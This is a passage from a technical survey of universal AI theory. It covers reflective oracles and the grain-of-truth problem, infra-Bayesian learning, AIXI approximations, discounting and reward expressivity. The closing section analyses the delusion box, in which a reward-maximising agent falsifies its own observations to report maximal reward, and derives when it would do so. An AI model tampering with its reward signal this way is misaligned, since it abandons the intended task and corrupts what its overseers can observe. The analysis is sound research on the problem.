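Game theorists had faced a similar difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who play the same game infinitely often and see each other's actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy, and in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by doing so. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players come to play approximately such an equilibrium if their priors satisfy the grain of truth condition, which requires each player to give positive prior probability to the policies that the others actually follow.

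The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, gives a small example using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, defecting gives a player a higher reward whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The class contains, for every $t$, the policy of cooperating until step $t$ or until the other player defects, and defecting from then on. It also contains the policy that defects only after the other player has. For any prior over this class, a Bayes-optimal player cooperates until the other player seems close enough to defecting, then defects forever. This policy is also in the class. If tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added to the class,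 the Bayes-optimal policy is no longer in it.

Matching pennies shows why deterministic prediction fails in general. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first gets a reward of 1 if the choices match, and the second gets it if they differ. If the first chooses heads and the second predicts this, the second chooses tails, but then the first should have chosen tails. Every pair of choices leaves one player with a better move, so two deterministic reward maximisers cannot both predict each other correctly.

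*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that unlimited computing power does not enable two players to predict each other. If each runs the other's program, the simulations nest forever and neither finishes. A device that solves the halting problem lets a player predict ordinary programs, but not an opponent that uses the same device. Classical game theory avoids this problem by letting players randomise. In matching pennies, for example, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads with probability 1/2. But classical game theory needs a list of the players in advance, whereas an agent like AIXI has to treat other agents as an ordinary part of its environment.

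### How a reflective oracle answers questions about itself

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device.

1. A query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$. It asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. The program may toss coins and may send queries to the oracle.
2. If $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the oracle must answer 1, meaning "yes". If $T$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1-p$, the oracle must answer 0.
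3. In all other cases the oracle may answer at random. This happens when the probability is exactly $p$, and it can also happen when $T$ sometimes fails to halt.

Writing $\lambda_T^O(a \mid x)$ for the probability that $T$ outputs $a$ when it uses oracle $O$, the consistency condition is

$$\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 1, \qquad \lambda_T^O(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 0 .$$

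A program can query the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. If the oracle always answered 0, the program would always output 1, and the answer would again be wrong. The only consistent option is for the oracle to answer 1 with probability 1/2. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

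One oracle can satisfy the condition for all programs at once, though this is not obvious. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier existence proof to programs with more than two possible outputs. The proof starts with a table that assigns a probability to every answer of the oracle and every output of every program, and these entries may contradict each other. A rule maps each table to a set of corrected tables, in which the answers fit the old output probabilities and the outputs follow from one further step of computation.

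Ky Fan's 1952 fixed-point theorem guarantees that some table is among its own corrections, and such a table is a reflective oracle. The theorem requires each set of corrections to be convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. The oracle must be allowed to randomise because the answers 0 and 1 are both acceptable at an exact tie, so convexity requires every probability between them to be acceptable too.

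The fixed-point proof does not show how to find an oracle, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein give a search procedure. At stage $k$ it considers only the first $k$ queries, rounds the answer probabilities to multiples of $2^{-k}$ and runs the programs for $k$ steps. If it finds no contradiction it moves on to stage $k+1$, and if it gets stuck it goes back and changes earlier answers. Each stage has finitely many options and a true oracle exists, so the search never runs out of options and its choice at each stage eventually stops changing. Some reflective oracles are therefore limit computable. It also follows that a reflective oracle does not solve the halting problem, because its random answers leave out too much information.

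### Matching pennies with an oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues define an agent that finds its best action with a single query. Let action 1 be heads and action 0 be tails, and let $u(a)$ be the agent's expected reward for action $a$. The agent asks whether a test program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and takes the answer as its action. The test program outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{1 + u(1) - u(0)}{2} ,$$

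which is above 1/2 exactly when heads is better.

Suppose the first player chooses heads with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. The first player expects a reward of $q$ for heads and $1-q$ for tails, so its test program outputs 1 with probability $q$. The second player expects $1-p$ for heads and $p$ for tails, so its test program outputs 1 with probability $1-p$.

If $q$ were above 1/2, the oracle would tell the first player to choose heads, making $p = 1$. The second player's test program would then never output 1, which would make $q = 0$. If $q$ were below 1/2, then $p$ would be 0 and $q$ would be 1. So $q$ must be 1/2, and the same reasoning gives $p = 1/2$. Each player only asks the oracle which action is better, but their choices are random because the two actions are tied and the oracle answers at random.

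Fallenstein and colleagues prove this in general for games in which each player moves once. Agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium.

### A class that contains its own Bayes-optimal agents

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein replace AIXI's class with the class of all environments that a program can compute with the help of one fixed reflective oracle. This class contains every computable environment whose probabilities sum to 1, and all its other environments have this property too. The probability that a program outputs 1 is the value of $p$ at which the oracle's answer changes from 1 to 0, which can be found by search. The oracle's answers determine output probabilities even for a program that never halts.

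The mixture over this class is also in the class, and a program with the oracle can compute an optimal policy for every environment in the class. That policy compares the values of the actions with a query like the one above, so it may randomise at ties. A deterministic optimal policy also exists, but a program with the oracle typically cannot compute it. Randomising therefore helps make an optimal policy computable, though it doesn't increase reward. The class contains the Bayes-optimal agents for its own mixture and environments in which several of them interact, so each agent's prior has a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the environment that contains the others.

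This does not guarantee that the agents learn to play well. In another example from the 2016 paper, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that there is an opponent. With dogmatic priors, the first can repeat heads, heads, tails forever while the second always chooses heads. The first wins two rounds in three, although it could win every round by always choosing heads. The second could also win every round, by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither changes, because both believe that any deviation leads to permanent zero reward.

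Thompson sampling removes this obstacle. If all players use it over this class, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that a given player's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response tends to 1. This holds even if the players don't know the game or that other players exist. The result covers only histories that occur in play, and players may respond badly after other histories because they never learn about them.

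### What the 2025 paper adds

According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns Bayes-optimal players in a known game. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of policies and a prior over it. When Bayes-optimal players with this prior repeat any known computable game forever, they eventually play nearly as they would in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. These players need no additional exploration and, contrary to a claim in the 2016 paper, need not know that their opponents are Bayesian.

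For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues obtain limit-computable Thompson-sampling policies whose play converges to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in every computable game, including games that never repeat. The players may have different sets of actions. The prior weights must sum to 1, but AIXI's usual weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ sum to less than 1. With those weights, drawing an environment at random would sometimes return nothing, leaving the agent's behaviour undefined.

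Earlier theorems had suggested that no large class could have a grain of truth. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in many repeated games, a class cannot meet four natural conditions at once. One condition is that every random policy in the class has a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions the random policy takes with more than some fixed probability. The oracle class violates this condition because it contains a policy that, at each step $t$, does the opposite of what the $t$-th program on a list would do, and every deterministic policy in the class disagrees with it at some step.

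Dean Foster and Peyton Young's 2001 argument is harder to dismiss. They add a tiny random number to each payoff. In matching pennies, the two actions then have exactly equal value with probability 0, so rational players stop randomising. Two deterministic players cannot predict each other correctly while both responding optimally, so learning fails. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, which excludes payoffs with arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also make the two values exactly equal by adjusting the players' beliefs through the probabilities it assigns to programs that do not halt. This reply removes the contradiction, but convergence in matching pennies then depends on ties that the oracle creates.

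### Many oracles, and the need to share one

Many reflective oracles exist, and they can lead to different behaviour. Suppose two drivers each choose the left or right side of the road, and each gets a reward of 1 if they choose the same side. One oracle makes both choose left, another makes both choose right, and a third makes them each toss a coin. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of such a one-move game corresponds to some oracle.

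If one driver uses the "left" oracle and the other uses the "right" oracle, each predicts that the other will choose the same side as itself, and both are wrong. The theorems rule this out because they assume that all agents share the same oracle. They show how agents can reason about each other without contradiction, but not how the agents come to agree on one of several equilibria.

Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real players, but suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. A single agent can use an oracle for its own beliefs even if the environment does not use it, as long as the true environment is in the resulting class. That class depends on the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues show that every probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle, but no single oracle makes all of them computable.

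### Infra-Bayesian theory

A larger hypothesis class does not help an agent with limited computing power. The physical world contains people and other machines that may be more complex than the agent, so no class the agent could search would include an exact description of the world. Infra-Bayesian theory, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, drops the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment completely.

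Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define a hypothesis $M$ as a rule that gives a convex set $M(a)$ of probability distributions over observations for each action $a$. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution always lies in the set. That distribution may change each time and may depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, a robot's hypothesis could give exact probabilities for how objects move when the robot pushes them, but a large set of distributions for what people will do. It can then be true without predicting people in detail.

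The agent values an action by its worst-case expected reward,

$$f^M(a) = \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}\,[r(a,o)] ,$$

where $o$ is the observation and $r(a,o)$ the reward. The Choquet value of a semimeasure also uses the worst member of a set of distributions, but there the set comes only from missing probability.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives an example with two slot-machine arms whose success rates can change at every step. The first arm's rate stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It does so even if the first arm has paid more so far, because an adversary could lower the first arm's rate as soon as the agent switched.

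### Updating without reversing a plan

If a worst-case agent simply applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set, it may abandon a plan it was right to make. Suppose a ball is red with probability 1/3, black with an unknown probability $q$ between 0 and 2/3, and otherwise yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent gets a reward of 1. Otherwise, it learns only that the ball is not yellow, bets on red or black, and gets a reward of 1 if the bet is correct.

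In advance, planning to bet on black is better. That plan wins unless the ball is red, so its value is 2/3 whatever $q$ is. A plan to bet on red wins unless the ball is black, which guarantees only 1/3. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, Bayes' rule gives a probability of black that may be as low as 0, while the probability of red is at least 1/3, so the agent would switch to red.

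Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by keeping a record of the reward expected from outcomes that the observation has ruled out. Here that reward is $\frac{2}{3} - q$, from the yellow ball. Adding it to the expected reward from each bet gives

$$\text{black: } q + \big(\tfrac{2}{3} - q\big) = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{red: } \tfrac{1}{3} + \big(\tfrac{2}{3} - q\big) = 1 - q \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{3} .$$

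The worst cases are the same as before the observation, so the agent keeps to its plan. If the set contains only one distribution, the record adds the same amount to every option, and the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

### A regret bound without full realizability

Appel and Kosoy compare the agent with the best worst-case reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. Over $T$ rounds, the regret of a policy $\pi$ is

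$$\text{Reg}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\theta \text{ consistent with } M} \Big( T \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}^\pi_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big] \Big) ,$$

where $\theta$ ranges over all environments that stay within the sets of $M$.

One of their theorems concerns robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action has a convex set of distributions over the next state and reward. They prove that some algorithm has a regret of at most order

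$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\, T}$$

after $T$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the length of an episode. The theorem requires the following conditions.

- $S$, $A$ and $H$ are finite, and every episode begins in the same starting state.
- The environment always chooses from the sets of some robust Markov decision process with these states and actions. The agent does not know which one.
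- At least one permitted behaviour of the environment keeps the expected reward for the rest of an episode at 1 or less, whatever the agent does.

The regret per episode falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves it. The best earlier bound on total regret grew as $T^{2/3}$. For a million episodes, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, while $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

The method resembles a prediction market. In its simplest form, each hypothesis has a bettor that wagers against the current forecast whenever the forecast and the hypothesis disagree. Because total wealth stays constant, the bettor for a true hypothesis cannot keep winning, so the forecast must eventually become consistent with that hypothesis. Another bettor profits when the forecast predicts too much reward. The agent then chooses actions that the forecast predicts will either earn nearly the guaranteed reward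 or provide useful evidence.

If several hypotheses are true, the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the highest of their guarantees. But if the only true hypothesis allows anything to happen, the theorem guarantees only the lowest possible reward. The theorem's setting is also far from AIXI's, because it has a finite set of states and each episode starts afresh, so no trap lasts beyond an episode. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can match its dependence on $T$.

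A small experiment in the infra-Bayesian reinforcement-learning paper shows a drawback of this caution. One arm succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also sometimes gives a reward of −1000. The Bayesian agent assigns a prior probability to its world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent considers both cases and prepares for the worse one.

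| Share of risky worlds | Bayesian's prior for "risky" | Median regret, infra-Bayesian | Median regret, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids a disaster when the Bayesian agent's prior is badly wrong. When the world is usually safe, the infra-Bayesian agent loses as much as an agent that pulls the worse arm 99 times. The experiment covers only problems without states, and the regret still grows linearly with time.

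### Smaller classes and computable agents

One can also restrict AIXI so that a computer can run it. Hutter's AIXI*tl* considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward. AIXI*tl* keeps the programs for which it can find a sufficiently short proof that this estimate is never too high, and follows the one with the highest estimate. It performs at least as well as any program within these limits that has such a proof.

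AIXI*tl* is computable but impractical, because its running time per action is of order $t \cdot 2^l$. Limiting program length to 100 bits still allows about $10^{30}$ programs. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power used for the largest machine-learning training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Growth at that rate would allow only two more bits per year, since each additional bit doubles the running time.

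In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built a practical agent by replacing the two parts of AIXI that require the most computation. Their Monte-Carlo approximation uses only prediction rules in which the next bit depends on at most the last $D$ bits, rather than all programs. For $D = 5$ there are 458,330 ways to arrange such a rule as a tree. An algorithm called context tree weighting averages over all of them, giving smaller trees more weight, in a time per bit that grows only in proportion to $D$. The agent then simulates a random sample of possible futures rather than searching them all. It learned several small games from experience alone, including noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a partly hidden version of Pac-Man.

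This approach requires a much stronger realizability assumption. If a button opens a door a thousand steps later and those steps take up more than $D$ bits, no rule in the class can represent the connection. In 2022 Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng addressed this limit by letting the agent select logical features of its history instead of relying on the most recent bits. They tested the agent on controlling epidemics in large contact networks. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues instead trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs so that the networks would learn to approximate Solomonoff's predictions. These networks predict sequences but do not choose actions.

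## Rewards, discounting and other goals

AIXI's only kind of goal is to maximise the expected discounted sum of bounded rewards, whatever class of environments it considers. This form can express more goals than it seems to, but it also gives the agent a reason to take control of the reward signal.

### Why the sum has to be finite

Without discounting, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step and an agent that receives 1 at every tenth step both collect an infinite total, so the totals don't show which agent did better. Discounting the rewards with weights that have a finite sum keeps the totals finite, provided that the rewards are bounded.

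AIXI would fail even over a single step if rewards were unbounded, because the universal prior gives too much weight to programs that output huge rewards. For every whole number $n$, one environment gives reward $2^n$ for action 0 and another gives reward $2^n$ for action 1. Specifying $n$ takes at most about $2\log_2 n$ bits, so each of these environments has a prior weight of at least $c/n^2$ for some constant $c$, and adds at least $c\,2^n/n^2$ to the expected reward of the action it rewards. These terms grow without limit, so both actions have infinite expected reward and AIXI has no basis for choosing between them.

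Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that an optimal policy can exist even if the weights have an infinite sum, as long as the environment's rewards shrink fast enough whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter had suggested leaving out discounting because an environment can itself make later rewards smaller. Leaving it out removes a direct way for the designer to set how far ahead the agent looks.

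### The effective horizon

The discount weights also set the agent's effective horizon $H$, beyond which at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight lies. Under geometric discounting, $\Gamma_t = \gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$, and the ratio $\Gamma_{t+H}/\Gamma_t$ is $\gamma^H$. The horizon is therefore

$$H = \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln \gamma},$$

rounded up. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.999 lengthens the horizon from 29 steps to 2,995. The agent's age $t$ has dropped out of the formula, so the horizon never changes. Lattimore and Hutter mention a common justification for geometric discounting: it suits an agent that has a constant probability $1-\gamma$ of dying at each step and does not care what happens afterwards.

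Power discounting uses the weights $\gamma_k = k^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$, and the agent's horizon grows with its age. For $\beta = 2$, the remaining weight $\Gamma_t$ is about $1/t$, which gives a horizon of about $19t$. The agent looks about 1,900 steps ahead at step 100 and 19,000 steps ahead at step 1,000.

### Keeping to a plan

Many people prefer \$50 in three years and three weeks to \$20 in three years, but prefer \$20 now to \$50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 plus a multiple of the delay, produces this reversal. If the delay is in weeks and the multiple is 1, \$20 now is worth 20 and \$50 in three weeks is worth 12.5. Evaluated three years earlier, the same payments are worth about 0.13 and 0.31. The person's plan therefore changes without any new information.

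To find out which rules avoid such reversals, Lattimore and Hutter write $d^k_t$ for the weight that an agent at time $k$ gives to a reward at time $t$. The rule is time consistent if, in every environment, the policies that are optimal under the weights of one time are also optimal under the weights of every other. They prove that this holds exactly when, for every $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k > 0$ such that

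$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \geq k .$$

The condition is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. It is also necessary. If the ratio between the weights of two future times changes as the agent ages, an environment can offer a choice between a reward at the earlier time and another at the later time, with sizes chosen so that the agent's preference switches.

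| Discounting | Weight at time $k$ on a reward at time $t$ | Horizon | Time consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | $\gamma^t$ | constant | yes |
| Power | $t^{-\beta}$ | grows with age | yes |
| Fixed lifetime $m$ | 1 if $t < m$, otherwise 0 | shrinks with age | yes |
| Constant horizon $H$ | 1 if $t - k < H$, otherwise 0 | constant | no |
| Hyperbolic | $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$ | none, as the sum is infinite | no |

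AIXI's weights depend only on the date of the reward, so its plans are always consistent. If the weights instead depend only on the delay $t-k$, geometric discounting is the only consistent rule, as Robert Strotz showed for continuous time in 1955.

An agent that discounts in a time-inconsistent way can miss out on all reward. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a reward once, and the amount is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent with a constant horizon of two steps compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and waits. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It does the same at every later step, so it never collects anything. An agent with a geometric discount factor of 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step, because the discounted amounts for the first four steps are 0.45, 0.54, 0.547 and 0.525, and they keep falling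 after that.

Practical approximations of AIXI often plan a fixed number of steps ahead, which is inconsistent in the same way. *Time Consistent Discounting* shows that the resulting loss, judged by the agent's initial weights, is at most about the total amount by which the weights change from step to step. A cut-off far enough in the future, or a rounding error in the weights, therefore causes little loss.

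An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Suppose it can take a reward of 4 now, or take 1 now and face a second choice: 3 at step 2, or 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. Its weights for the three steps are initially 2, 1 and 2, so it values the three reward sequences at 8, 5 and 9. It prefers the last, but at step 2 its weights for steps 2 and 3 will be 3 and 1, and it will choose the immediate 3, then worth 9, over the alternative, then worth 6. Taking 1 now would therefore lead to the sequence it initially values at 5, so it should take the 4.

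Lattimore and Hutter prove that there is always a policy that no single self wants to deviate from. There may be several such policies. In the waiting example, one collects at odd steps and another at even steps, and the theory doesn't determine which one the selves should agree on. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* uses the same approach for agents whose discount factor changes over time.

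### Rewards of zero and one

Restricting rewards to 0 and 1 often does not change what the agent should do. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studies an environment that replaces each reward $r$ between 0 and 1 with a random reward that is 1 with probability $r$ and 0 otherwise. A reward of 0.7 becomes a 70 per cent chance of 1, so the expected reward at that step is the same.

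But binary rewards give the agent less information. In one of Catt's examples, the first reward is 0, 1/2 or 1, and the average reward at every later step is 1, 2/3 or 1/3 respectively. Any rule that turns the first reward into a single bit gives two of these cases the same history, although their values differ. Binary rewards therefore cannot preserve the value of every history in every environment, but they can if neither the environment's future nor the policy depends on past rewards. Markov decision processes, whether fully or partially observable, satisfy the condition on the environment. In these processes, an optimal policy for the original rewards is also optimal for the binary ones.

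Catt also argues that a Bayesian agent can still learn. Catt's proof is incomplete because it treats a quantity that varies with the history as a constant, but the result has a short proof. Converting a computable environment's rewards to zeros and ones gives another computable environment, which has positive weight in the mixture over binary-reward environments. On-policy convergence therefore applies to an agent that receives these rewards.

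The choice of rewards can affect how well an agent does in the limit, so the thesis's abstract is too strong in concluding that it has no effect. Suppose the size of the first reward tells the agent which of three equally likely doors leads to permanent reward, and the agent may open only one. If it sees the exact size, it always succeeds, but if the reward is reduced to one bit, it succeeds at most two times in three.

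Sending the reward as several binary digits over several steps keeps the information. The discounting then has to change, because with equal weights the digits of 100 add up to less than those of 011, although 100 is the larger number. Catt halves the weight with each successive digit. Alexander and Pedersen leave open whether frameworks with binary, whole-number, rational and real rewards are equivalent under the translations they study.

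### Goals that real numbers may not express

In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) argues that rewards are too restricted even when they can be any real number. If the rewards in an endless series rise by at least a fixed positive amount each time, they eventually exceed any given real number, however small that amount is. Suppose that each song in an endless series is significantly more beautiful than the last, and that one further song is significantly more beautiful than all of them. Real-valued rewards cannot rise by at least a fixed amount for every significant increase in beauty, because the rewards in the series would eventually exceed the further song's reward. Alexander's less speculative example is a task in which the agent writes mathematical theories and earns more for stronger ones.

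Alexander uses an example with two buttons to show that a very large reward cannot always stand in for an infinite one. The red button always gives 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time, and 0 otherwise. If the infinite reward is replaced by a million, then after about a million presses the next blue reward is more than a million presses away, and the red button looks better. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that knows the rule switches to red much sooner, after the 1,024th press. Making the blue rewards grow with the waiting time would fix the example, but Alexander objects that the designer would then be writing the solution into the rewards.

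Alexander suggests training agents on preferences between actions instead, or using number systems that contain infinite quantities. The simplest such system compares numbers by their largest infinite part first. Alexander finds this system still too narrow, and considers the much richer surreal numbers promising but hardly practical.

The argument depends on the fixed gap. The numbers 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on correctly rank an endless series of songs below one that scores 1, but the differences shrink, as Alexander acknowledges. AIXI's percepts also form a finite set, so a single reward has finitely many possible values, and the designer can rank those using real numbers with any gaps. Infinite rewards would also cause a new problem under uncertainty. A surgical agent that assigned an infinitely negative reward to a patient's death would compare treatments only by the risk of death. AIXI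 gives some probability to an infinite reward after any action, so finite rewards would only break ties.

### Utility over whole histories

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* removes the reward from the definition. A utility function $u$ gives a non-negative number to every complete history, including those that end early, and the value of a policy is its expected utility:

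$$V^\pi_{\nu,u} = \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\,[\,u(h)\,] .$$

The agent follows a policy that maximises this value in the universal mixture $\xi$. Percepts need only contain observations, and the discounted sum of rewards is one possible choice of $u$.

Some utility functions have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter's counterexample is an environment that gives a reward only once, when the agent first takes action 1. If this happens at step $t$, the reward is $1 - 1/t$, with no discounting. Acting at step 100 gives 0.99, and acting at step 101 gives slightly more. Waiting one more step always gives a larger reward, but an agent that waits forever gets 0, so no policy is best. This differs from the problem with the two-step horizon, where the agent always had a best plan but kept abandoning it.

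Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring $u$ to be continuous. For every infinite history $h$,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\; \inf_{h' \text{ begins with } h_{1:n}} u(h') \;=\; u(h) \;=\; \lim_{n\to\infty}\; \sup_{h' \text{ begins with } h_{1:n}} u(h') .$$

The infimum and supremum are the lowest and highest utilities still possible after $n$ steps. Continuity means that both converge to the utility of the history that occurs, so events in the distant future can change the utility only slightly. The counterexample violates this condition at the history in which the agent never acts. That history has utility 0, but utilities close to 1 are still possible however long the agent has waited.

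Continuity guarantees an optimal policy for the same reason that discounting does. The existence proof for discounted rewards needed only finite sets of actions and percepts and the fact that late rewards hardly matter. Continuity similarly ensures that late parts of a history hardly affect $u$.

Continuity of the utility function is sufficient for an optimal policy to exist, but not necessary. Suppose that utility is 1 if the agent never breaks a certain vase and 0 if it ever does. This function is not continuous, because the agent may always break the vase later. But in an environment that never ends, there is still a policy with the highest chance of never breaking it.

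### When a utility function is a sum of rewards

Every continuous utility function can be turned into a sum of rewards, if each reward may depend on the entire history. Let $U(h_{1:t})$ be the lowest utility still possible after step $t$. The agent receives the increase in this number at each step:

$$r_t = U(h_{1:t}) - U(h_{<t}) .$$

The first $n$ rewards add up to $U(h_{1:n})$ minus the starting value of $U$, which is a constant. By continuity, $U(h_{1:n})$ converges to $u(h)$, so the total reward on an infinite history is $u(h)$ minus this constant, which does not affect any choice.

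This sum has no discounting. If the designer fixes the discount weights in advance, some continuous goals cannot be expressed as rewards. For example, suppose the utility is $1/t$ when the agent first takes action 1 at step $t$. At step 100, the utility can still vary by 0.01, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the remaining weight is about 0.00003 of its initial amount, and the ratio between the two grows without bound. The weights $\gamma_k = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}$ fall slowly enough for this goal, because with these weights a reward of 1 at every step from $t$ onwards adds up to exactly $1/t$. Every continuous utility function has suitable weights with a finite sum.

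Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, is that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal the agent receives. The construction above supports this for continuous utilities over histories, at least as a claim about which histories the agent prefers. However, the agent in that construction computes the rewards itself, whereas Sutton's signal comes from outside.

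Bowling, Martin, Abel and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), ask which preferences fit a reward that depends only on the current transition, meaning one step of interaction. They give five axioms. Four are the standard ones of expected utility theory. The fifth concerns two possible futures that follow the same first transition $x$. In effect, it requires that adding $x$ in front of both futures multiplies the difference in their utility by a factor $\gamma(x)$ that does not depend on the futures. The utility then satisfies

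$$u(x h) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\, u(h) .$$

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate what this excludes with a diner who dislikes eating the same food twice in a row. If the diner eats pizza tonight, they prefer a different dish tomorrow, and if they eat that dish tonight, they prefer pizza tomorrow. Tonight's meal reverses the ranking of tomorrow's meals, but multiplying the difference between their rewards by a non-negative factor cannot reverse its sign. So a reward for single meals cannot express this preference, although a reward that depends on the last two meals can.

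*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) likewise proves that rewards based only on the current state and action cannot express some tasks. Suppose an agent should take the same action in two states, but it can be either A or B. If such a reward makes "always A" and "always B" both optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so taking A in one state and B in the other is optimal too. A reward that depends on history can instead favor repeating the first action. AIXI's environments can produce such rewards, so these negative results do not limit it.

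### Knowledge as the goal

Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents have no external reward. The first version, from 2011, seeks observations it does not expect. Its utility after a fixed number of steps $m$ is the surprise of the percepts so far, $-\log \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$. This works well in a class of deterministic environments because each surprising percept rules out the environments that predicted something else.

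An agent that maximizes expected surprise can fail to learn in a random environment. Suppose that one action shows a screen of noise with 256 patterns, which are equally likely under every hypothesis. Another action reveals which of two equally likely hypotheses is true. The agent always chooses the noise and learns nothing, because the noise gives 8 bits of expected surprise at every step, while the informative action gives 1 bit, and only once.

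The version that Orseau and colleagues introduced in 2013 maximises expected information gain, the change in the agent's beliefs that BayesExp uses to decide when to explore. For a single percept $e$ and weights that sum to 1, the two quantities differ by exactly the noise:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_e \xi(e)\log \xi(e)}_{\text{expected surprise}} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e \nu(e)\log\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}}_{\text{expected information gain}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_\nu w(\nu)\Big(-\sum_e \nu(e)\log\nu(e)\Big)}_{\text{noise}} .$$

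The screen contributes $0 + 8$ bits and the informative action contributes $1 + 0$, so the second agent chooses the informative action. In deterministic environments the noise term is zero and the two agents coincide. Leike adds that missing probability can also mislead the surprise-seeking agent, even when every environment is deterministic.

Leike and Hutter report that both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Exploration is their whole goal, so they never have to trade it off against reward. But that goal depends on their prior, so changing the reference machine changes what counts as worth knowing.

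### The delusion box

AIXI's definition does not require the agent to earn its reward by doing the work its designer meant to reward. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines this problem with a device called the delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent and can change any observation before it reaches the agent. One part of each action acts on the environment, and the other is a program for the box. The environment and the box together are still computable, so AIXI's assumptions all hold.

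A reward-maximising agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having such a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it has one but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, since the reward cannot exceed 1 even if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

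$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r} .$$

If honest work brings 0.5 per step, a probability of 2/3 is enough.

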